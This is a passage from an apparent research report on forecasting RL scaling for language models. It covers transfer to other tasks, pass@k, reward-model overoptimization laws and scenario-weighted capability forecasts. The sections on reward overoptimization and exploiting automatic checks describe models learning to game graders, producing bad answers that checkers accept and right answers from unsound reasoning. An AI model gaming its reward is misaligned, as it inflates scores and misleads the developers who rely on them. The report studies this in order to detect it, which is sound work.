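The general form of the curve carries over best. The same law fitted Qwen and Llama models, the sigmoid fitted both of Khatri and colleagues' models, and the link between pretraining loss and performance after RL appeared in both chess and mathematics. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* treats such equations as a "reading device" for working out what changed between runs rather than as universal laws, which is a reasonable way to use them here.

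A slope fitted to smaller models can also be used for a larger model in the same family if the data and recipe stay the same. Tan and colleagues' predictions were within about 15% for the largest Qwen and Llama models, which were roughly two and nine times the size of the next largest in their families. The constants are much less reliable across families. Those fitted to the Qwen instruct models would overestimate the slope of the 70B Llama model by about a third.

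A developer has to measure the curve's height, midpoint and ceiling again for the new model. They can start by measuring its pretraining loss and its success rate before RL, then run RL long enough to find the local slope. If the model solves nearly all or nearly none of the test problems, the slope will be misleadingly small. The developer should also check that the recipe is stable on the new model, since GSPO runs that recovered on the 8B model did not recover on Scout. Finding the ceiling still requires a run that has begun to level off.

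Outside forecasters have less information. OpenAI and Anthropic published some pretraining losses in 2026, but losses are comparable only when measured on the same test text, split into tokens the same way. Nobody has published a formula that converts those losses into performance after RL. The chess formula can't be used for this because its constants describe models with at most 680 million parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

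## Whether gains in training carry over to other tasks

Most RL scaling laws predict success on problems that resemble the training problems. Forecasters usually also want to know about other tasks, for example whether a model trained on competition mathematics will get better at science or software. Khatri and colleagues chose the narrower target on purpose, following the practice in pretraining research, and suggest that outside benchmarks may be the wrong measure for studying predictable scaling. They found that validation and benchmark scores tend to rise together, but left a full study of generalization to others.

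### Where the scores separate

In the paper's own runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. Larger batches avoided this stall and also raised the ceiling on the validation score, though the ceiling was only slightly lower with 512 answers per batch (0.605) than with the standard 768.

Khatri and colleagues report that longer answers, fewer answers cut off at the length limit, and a larger model also seemed to help on outside benchmarks. Longer answers and a larger model raised the validation ceiling too. Comparing ceilings may therefore help a developer pick a recipe that generalizes better.

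Scores on the training problems are a worse guide than validation scores. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on separate problems of the same kind stayed near 72%. A law fitted to the training scores could have predicted later training scores well without showing that the model had stopped improving on the separate problems.

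### The same training with opposite results

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems as Qwen3-14B-Base, for the same 200 steps. They then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of them, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows scores on a selection of tests before and after RL.

| Test | Qwen3-14B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
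|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
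| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

One of Qwen's failures on ToolUse shows how a model can get better at mathematics but worse at using tools. The prompt was a request for five facts about axolotls. Before RL, the model made one correct call to a fact-finding tool and stopped. After RL, it made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call several times, which the grader marked as wrong.

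The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. Qwen was a raw pretrained model, whereas Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, and Gemma also gained much less in mathematics. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected format, such as its rise from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. There was only one run per model, and a few of the score changes that went in opposite directions were smaller than one point.

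Still, predicting Gemma's transfer from Qwen's would have given the wrong direction of change on most of these tests. Transfer also depends on the training data. With programming problems added to its training set, Qwen scored 30.2% on CodeContests instead of 23.6%, but its ToolUse score fell further, to 20.6%.

Cheng and colleagues explain these differences with the strategy model they used to derive the scaling laws. When RL strengthens the strategies rewarded in training, the change spreads to another task in proportion to how similarly the model represents that task and the training problems. If one of the strengthened strategies works on the new task, the score can rise. If none of them works, RL suppresses the strategies that do work there. This accounts for the mixed results, but the similarities are hard to measure in a real model, so the explanation is little help in predicting whether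 the score on a new task will rise or fall.

### More reliable or more capable?

A rise in pass@1 could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. Because a model with many attempts can guess the right answer, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its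 25 problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of its 25. They concluded that current RL makes solutions the base model can already produce easier to find, and that the base model limits which problems the RL-trained model can solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

The ProRL study by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suggested otherwise. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

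Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. This table shows Qwen's results before and after RL on mathematics, with sampling settings slightly different from those in the previous table.

| Test | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
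| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

The clearest gain with 1,024 attempts was on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. Pass@1024 there reached 67% with programming problems added to the training data. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, though its pass@1 fell. This fits the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, that RL mostly strengthens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the limit of its ability.

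The AIME results are much weaker evidence. Each year has 30 questions, and the drop in 2024 comes from two questions that the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. The rise in 2025 also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. Neither change is statistically significant. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model that varies its answers enough will eventually pick the right one. The fall from 100% on that test may only mean that the trained model varies its guesses less.

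Some losses are real, though. After RL with added programming problems, the model failed to solve 22 CodeContests problems that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not. The base model had solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL every program the model wrote for it was too slow.

### Replies to the claim that RL adds nothing

Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@k is a poor test of whether RL adds abilities, because ordinary RL is biased against pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 on that problem from 23% to 40%. But if p is one in eight, pass@256 is already nearly 100%. A problem with one correct answer in a group of eight is probably near that point, so further training on it can't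 raise its pass@256. That training can still make the model's answers more alike, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

Their experiments support this. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where every answer in the sampled group was wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

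*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over three rounds. In each round, they first gave the model a few solutions written by a teacher model for 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and then ran RL. This shows that a training pipeline can, with very little outside help, extend the range of problems a model can solve, though not that RL can do so alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions extend that range.

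Studies of models' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in RL but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the model's behaviour.

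The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new composite abilities by improving sub-tasks that the model can already do. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task about twice in 100 million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task in about 8% of attempts, even though it could already do every step before RL.

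### What this means for the ceiling

If RL only makes existing solutions more reliable, the base model's pass@k at large k is an upper limit on pass@1 after RL, and a forecaster can measure it before training. Pass@1 usually stays well below that limit. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each left pass@1 about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. In the table above, Qwen's pass@1 after RL is well below the base model's pass@1024 on every test, including BoxNet. For runs of this size, the dispute makes little difference to a forecast of pass@1.

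Whether RL can combine skills into new abilities matters more for very long runs. If it can, a limit measured on the base model is too low, and the actual limit depends on which problems the developer trains on and for how long. The measured limit also depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. On BoxNet, the base model scored 30% with 256 attempts and 34% with 1,024, and its score would keep rising with more, so neither figure measures its true capacity.

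*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that developers should put more compute into pretraining if RL sharpens abilities a model already has, and more into RL if it discovers new ones. In its chess experiments, the better choice depended on the measure. For pass@1, the best share of compute for RL in the 20M-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For pass@16, larger models hardly improved during RL, and extra pretraining often helped more.

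### Reward overoptimization

When the reward doesn't measure what the developer wants, the score can keep rising while real performance falls. The classic law for this comes from an older form of RL, which scores each answer with a reward model instead of a program. The reward model is trained on human comparisons of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human judgements to measure the effect, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they trained a language model against these. The true reward, as judged by the gold model, followed

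R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

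To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

dR/dd = a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1)

The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative, so this is a maximum. The true reward there is b exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the starting model as the peak.

The constant a hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, performance peaks at d = 2.7 with a height of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises its height to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before performance declines, and performance reaches a higher peak. The size of the language model made much less difference. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

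Gao and colleagues warned against extending the law to more capable models, which might actively exploit the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the law to the amount of data. They found that the achievable true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%.

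### Exploiting automatic checks

There is no reason to expect the same curve from a program that compares a final number or runs tests, because it is not a learned imitation of human judgement. But such a program can still accept bad answers, and models can learn to produce them, as in the experiments with faulty checkers described earlier. The evidence so far is a set of separate cases rather than a fitted law. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports, citing Alam and Rastogi (2025), that gains in combinatorial optimization can come from superficial heuristics. It also warns that as rewards become less independent of the model being trained, measured gains depend more on exploitable patterns in the evaluator.

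A model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read their RL-trained model's solutions to the six hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for only four. Cheng and colleagues note that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change pass@k comparisons.

A held-out validation set does not protect against reward hacking if the program that grades the training problems also grades the validation set. A trick that earns undeserved credit on training problems will usually earn it on new ones, so the validation score rises too. Neither the sigmoid nor the log-linear law can fall after rising, so a forecaster who fits one to that score would also miss a peak in real performance.

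### Which measures to use

Pass@1 on held-out problems is the best-supported basis for forecasting performance on similar problems, provided the checker is sound. Any other forecast requires scores on the task in question from several points in the run, and these should be fitted separately. An average over many benchmarks is steadier than any single one, but it can hide opposite movements like those in the Qwen and Gemma results. If scores on outside tasks flatten while validation scores keep rising, the validation curve is no longer a useful proxy for them.

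Pass@k is useful for estimating how much further RL can improve a model when the test has hundreds of problems and the answers are hard to guess. It's also the right measure when users can check many attempts automatically, as with formal proofs. To detect whether a model is exploiting its grader, a developer can regrade a sample of answers with a stricter checker that wasn't used in training, or have people read them. A growing gap between the two grades would be a reason to stop extrapolating the original score.

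## How forecasters should weigh the risk that a trend breaks

The recipe, data, base model and test often all change between a published curve and the next model. Extending a single line through those changes gives one number without showing how far off it could be. A forecaster can instead describe several ways the trend could continue or break, predict the result in each case, and assign each case a probability.

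### From a curve to a set of scenarios

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the law's regime: the model, recipe, training data, range of compute and measure of success behind the fit. Treat anything unpublished as a possible difference.
2. Calculate the extrapolation ratio.
3. List what will differ in the new regime.
4. For each difference, judge whether it is likelier to move the ceiling, the efficiency or the link between the score and real tasks.
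5. Turn the differences into scenarios, weight them, and report the whole range of results.

The extrapolation ratio shows how far a forecast goes beyond existing tests. Tests on language models mostly had ratios of 2 to 4, and Zheng and colleagues' hundredfold forecasts for two video games were both too high. As a rule of thumb, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and AI research, suggests that a trend over time will last about as long again as it already has. The equivalent rule for compute would let data spanning a factor of ten support a forecast at ten times the compute. That seems too generous for RL, because two sigmoids can agree across such a range and then end up 12 percentage points apart.

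The next table applies the fourth step to some common changes.

| Change | What it most likely moves | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software for generating answers | Efficiency | Less compute for the same score |
| Larger batch or longer answers | Ceiling and efficiency | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More varied environments | Ceiling | Higher |
| Better pretrained model | Ceiling and efficiency | Higher ceiling, with an uncertain midpoint |
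| Checker that the model can exploit | Link to real tasks | Score overstates the gain |
| Test in a different subject | Link to real tasks | Either |

If only efficiency changes, the forecaster can usually rescale the compute axis. If the ceiling might change, the forecaster needs a separate scenario for that. If it is unclear whether gains on the test carry over to real tasks, the forecaster also has to predict how much of the gain will carry over.

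### A worked example

The invented curve from earlier has a starting success rate of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60 and B = 1. The run has just reached the curve's midpoint, a success rate of 0.40, at 10,000 GPU-hours. The forecaster wants to predict the success rate at 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Scenario | Calculation | Success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log-linear trend continues | 0.40 + 0.230 | 0.630 | 25% |
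| The sigmoid holds | 0.20 + 0.40/1.1 | 0.564 | 40% |
| A better recipe raises the ceiling to 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.50/1.1 | 0.655 | 25% |
| The run stalls | No further gain | 0.400 | 10% |

These illustrative weights give a mean of about 0.59, close to the sigmoid's 0.56, and a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. The stalled run accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, despite its weight of only 10%.

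Different weights can give almost the same mean but a very different forecast. A developer with a stable run and no plans to change the recipe might nearly rule out a stall or a new ceiling. An outsider who expects a new recipe and can't see whether training is stable might put most of the weight on those two scenarios.

| Forecaster | Weights (line / sigmoid / better recipe / stall) | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of exceeding 0.60 | Chance of a stall |
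|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 25 / 70 / 5 / 0% | 0.58 | 3.3 | 30% | 0% |
| First example | 25 / 40 / 25 / 10% | 0.59 | 7.3 | 50% | 10% |
| Outsider | 20 / 10 / 50 / 20% | 0.59 | 9.8 | 70% | 20% |

Suppose the developer has promised extra safety tests for any model that exceeds 0.60. The chance of needing them ranges from 30% to 70%, although the three means are within a percentage point of each other. An investor deciding whether to pay for the run may care more about the chance of a stall. The mean doesn't give either probability, and none of the four scenarios predicts 0.59.

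Even the widest of these spreads is probably too narrow, because the table treats each scenario's result as exact. One of the sigmoids that fit the early data almost equally well reaches 0.68, above every score in the table, and a collapse could push the score below 0.40. The better recipe might also learn more slowly. In the ScaleRL experiments, a larger batch raised the ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute at the midpoint. If the better recipe's midpoint were 40,000 GPU-hours instead of 10,000, its score at 100,000 GPU-hours would be only 0.56, no higher than the old recipe's.

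### Where the weights can come from

A curve's past forecasting errors are a better basis for its weight than how closely it fits old data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to measure these errors for trends over time. It fitted eight curves to the early data from four capability measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It then predicted later results, added one data point to the fit, and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the following six months.

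On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. However, several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. When this happens, a forecaster should give some weight to each curve that performs almost as well as the best one.

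RL runs offer far fewer tests of this kind. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs, of which one stayed closer to the line and the other levelled off. The ScaleRL runs support the sigmoid over the line, at least for a fixed recipe and problems like those in training. This evidence justifies giving the sigmoid more weight than the line in the example, but not dropping the line.

### Which way old curves tend to miss

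Old curves underestimate performance when recipes and environments improve. According to Epoch AI, developers since o1 and o3 have put much of their effort into applying RL to new subjects instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. A curve for competition mathematics may therefore miss most of what they achieved. Developers are also prepared to pay for new environments. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

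Saturation, scarce data and cost raise the risk that a trend breaks. In its 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI warned that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems, and that the experiments needed to choose problems and rewards could cost far more than the main run. A later comparison by Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If experiments have to grow with the run, making an RL run ten times larger costs much more than the run alone.

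The likely direction of error depends on the kind of curve. A curve fitted to a single run leaves out later improvements to the recipe, so it will often be too low for the next model. A trend across successive models already includes such improvements, and it will be too high if they stop or if compute becomes too expensive.

Forecasters can easily count recipe progress twice. Suppose successive models gained 15 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, 10 from the compute and 5 from better recipes. A forecaster who extends this trend and then adds 5 points for better recipes predicts a gain of 20, which would be justified only if recipe progress were about to double. A forecaster who extends a single run's curve should add the 5 points, because that curve includes only the gain from compute. The line in the worked example comes from a single run, so a separate scenario for a better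 recipe is legitimate.

### Whether older limits held for newer models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of openly available models to test whether limits on performance hold when post-training changes. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. They avoided the single best score because it can be a fluke. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.48 on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 0.08.

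They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a sigmoid to each of the first three, and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. The limits in the table come from a fit to all periods together.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10^24 operations of pretraining | Did older limits hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 0.70 | Yes |
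| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.56 | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.83 | Less well, especially the earliest |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | No, the limit kept rising |

On the first four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a two-point error can mean that 4% of models beat the limit, double the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped moderately.

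Post-training also raises scores most on IFEval and MATH Level 5, so the limits held mainly where the recipe made little difference. In a separate fit by model size and release date, the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the earliest date to 0.94 at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. RL is a plausible cause of the rise in mathematics, since a program can easily check the answers, but the data don't separate RL from other kinds of post-training. For tests like MATH Level 5, a forecaster should give extra weight to scenarios in which the old limit proves too low.

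Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026, and again found exceptions mainly in mathematics. But they plot results against pretraining compute, not RL compute, and their tests across periods stay within the earlier models' compute range. Although the study is good evidence about how well limits hold over time as recipes change, it doesn't test whether a curve can predict the result of using ten times as much compute.

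### How published forecasts treated RL

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon end and warned that progress in reasoning models might slow too. It also said that better data and algorithms might have driven most of the progress and could keep doing so after compute growth slowed.

Epoch AI's capability index shows no slowdown through June 2026. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If growth had dropped back to 6 points a year at the start of 2026, the best score would have been about 158 by 9 June. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

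No model released over the next two months beat that score. By mid-August, the frontier was two points below the trend, but still inside the 90% range for the next record-setting model. For early December, the trend predicts about 169, with a range of 165 to 175. A new record of 164 then would be a reason to give a slowdown more weight.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project leaned more clearly towards a slowdown. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo attributed the recent speed-up largely to a rapid expansion of RL that companies could not sustain once it took up most of their training compute. He expected progress to start falling back towards its long-run rate at about that time. His forecast for when AI would fully automate coding depended heavily on the rate of progress he assumed. He got 2034 when he used exponential growth in METR's time horizon and left his other settings alone, and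 2030 when he used the doubling time of about four months seen since companies scaled up RL.

The fast trend continued. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the revision came from METR's new version of its measure rather than from faster progress. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026) said that by early March, their time-horizon prediction from mid-January already looked clearly too conservative.

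Lifland's earlier forecast also shows how hard it is to allow for unknown errors. In December, he moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and left out possible data shortages. A similar delay had improved his previous forecast, but this time the new evidence favored an earlier date. Kokotajlo also added a year, but he widened his range in both directions, which is safer when the direction of the errors is unknown.

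All of these forecasts underestimated progress in 2026, as did Ord's secondary expectation of a slowdown. The time-horizon forecasts relied on the same measure, so the misses are not independent. They also do not show that RL compute kept producing the same returns, because it was not the only source of progress.

The apparent trend also depends on which models are counted. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed includes models that the company has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace. An outsider and a developer can therefore reasonably assign different probabilities to continued acceleration.

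A forecast can also predict benchmark results correctly but misjudge the practical effect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score.

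Epoch AI similarly warns in its report that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, a forecaster who cares about useful work should weigh the benchmark score separately from how much of the gain carries over to that work.

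### What would change the weights most

In the worked example, the best next step is to continue the run to 20,000 GPU-hours. The line and the sigmoid both predict about 0.47 at that point, while a stalled run would still be at 0.40. Ruling out a stall would raise the forecast's mean from 0.59 to 0.61 and cut its standard deviation from 7.3 points to 4.0. The run would have to continue to 40,000 GPU-hours to start distinguishing the line from the sigmoid. Even then, forecasters should keep some weight on failure, because stable runs can collapse late.

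Outsiders need developers to publish more. A record of failed runs would probably help most, because the 10% weight on a stall is a guess and it produces most of the spread in the example. If developers also put GPU-hours on their RL charts and published the forecasts they made before each run ended, outsiders could calculate each forecast's extrapolation ratio and error.

Two experiments would help with the other scenarios. A developer could fit both laws near the midpoint of a run, then continue with the same recipe and data to ten times the compute. That would be expensive, but it would test the forecast people want to make. A developer with a new base model could also compare its results with and without additional RL, which would show how much of the recent progress came from the base model and how much from the additional RL. If the same developer tracked scores on real internal tasks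 during the run, forecasters could see whether gains on the validation set carry over to useful work.
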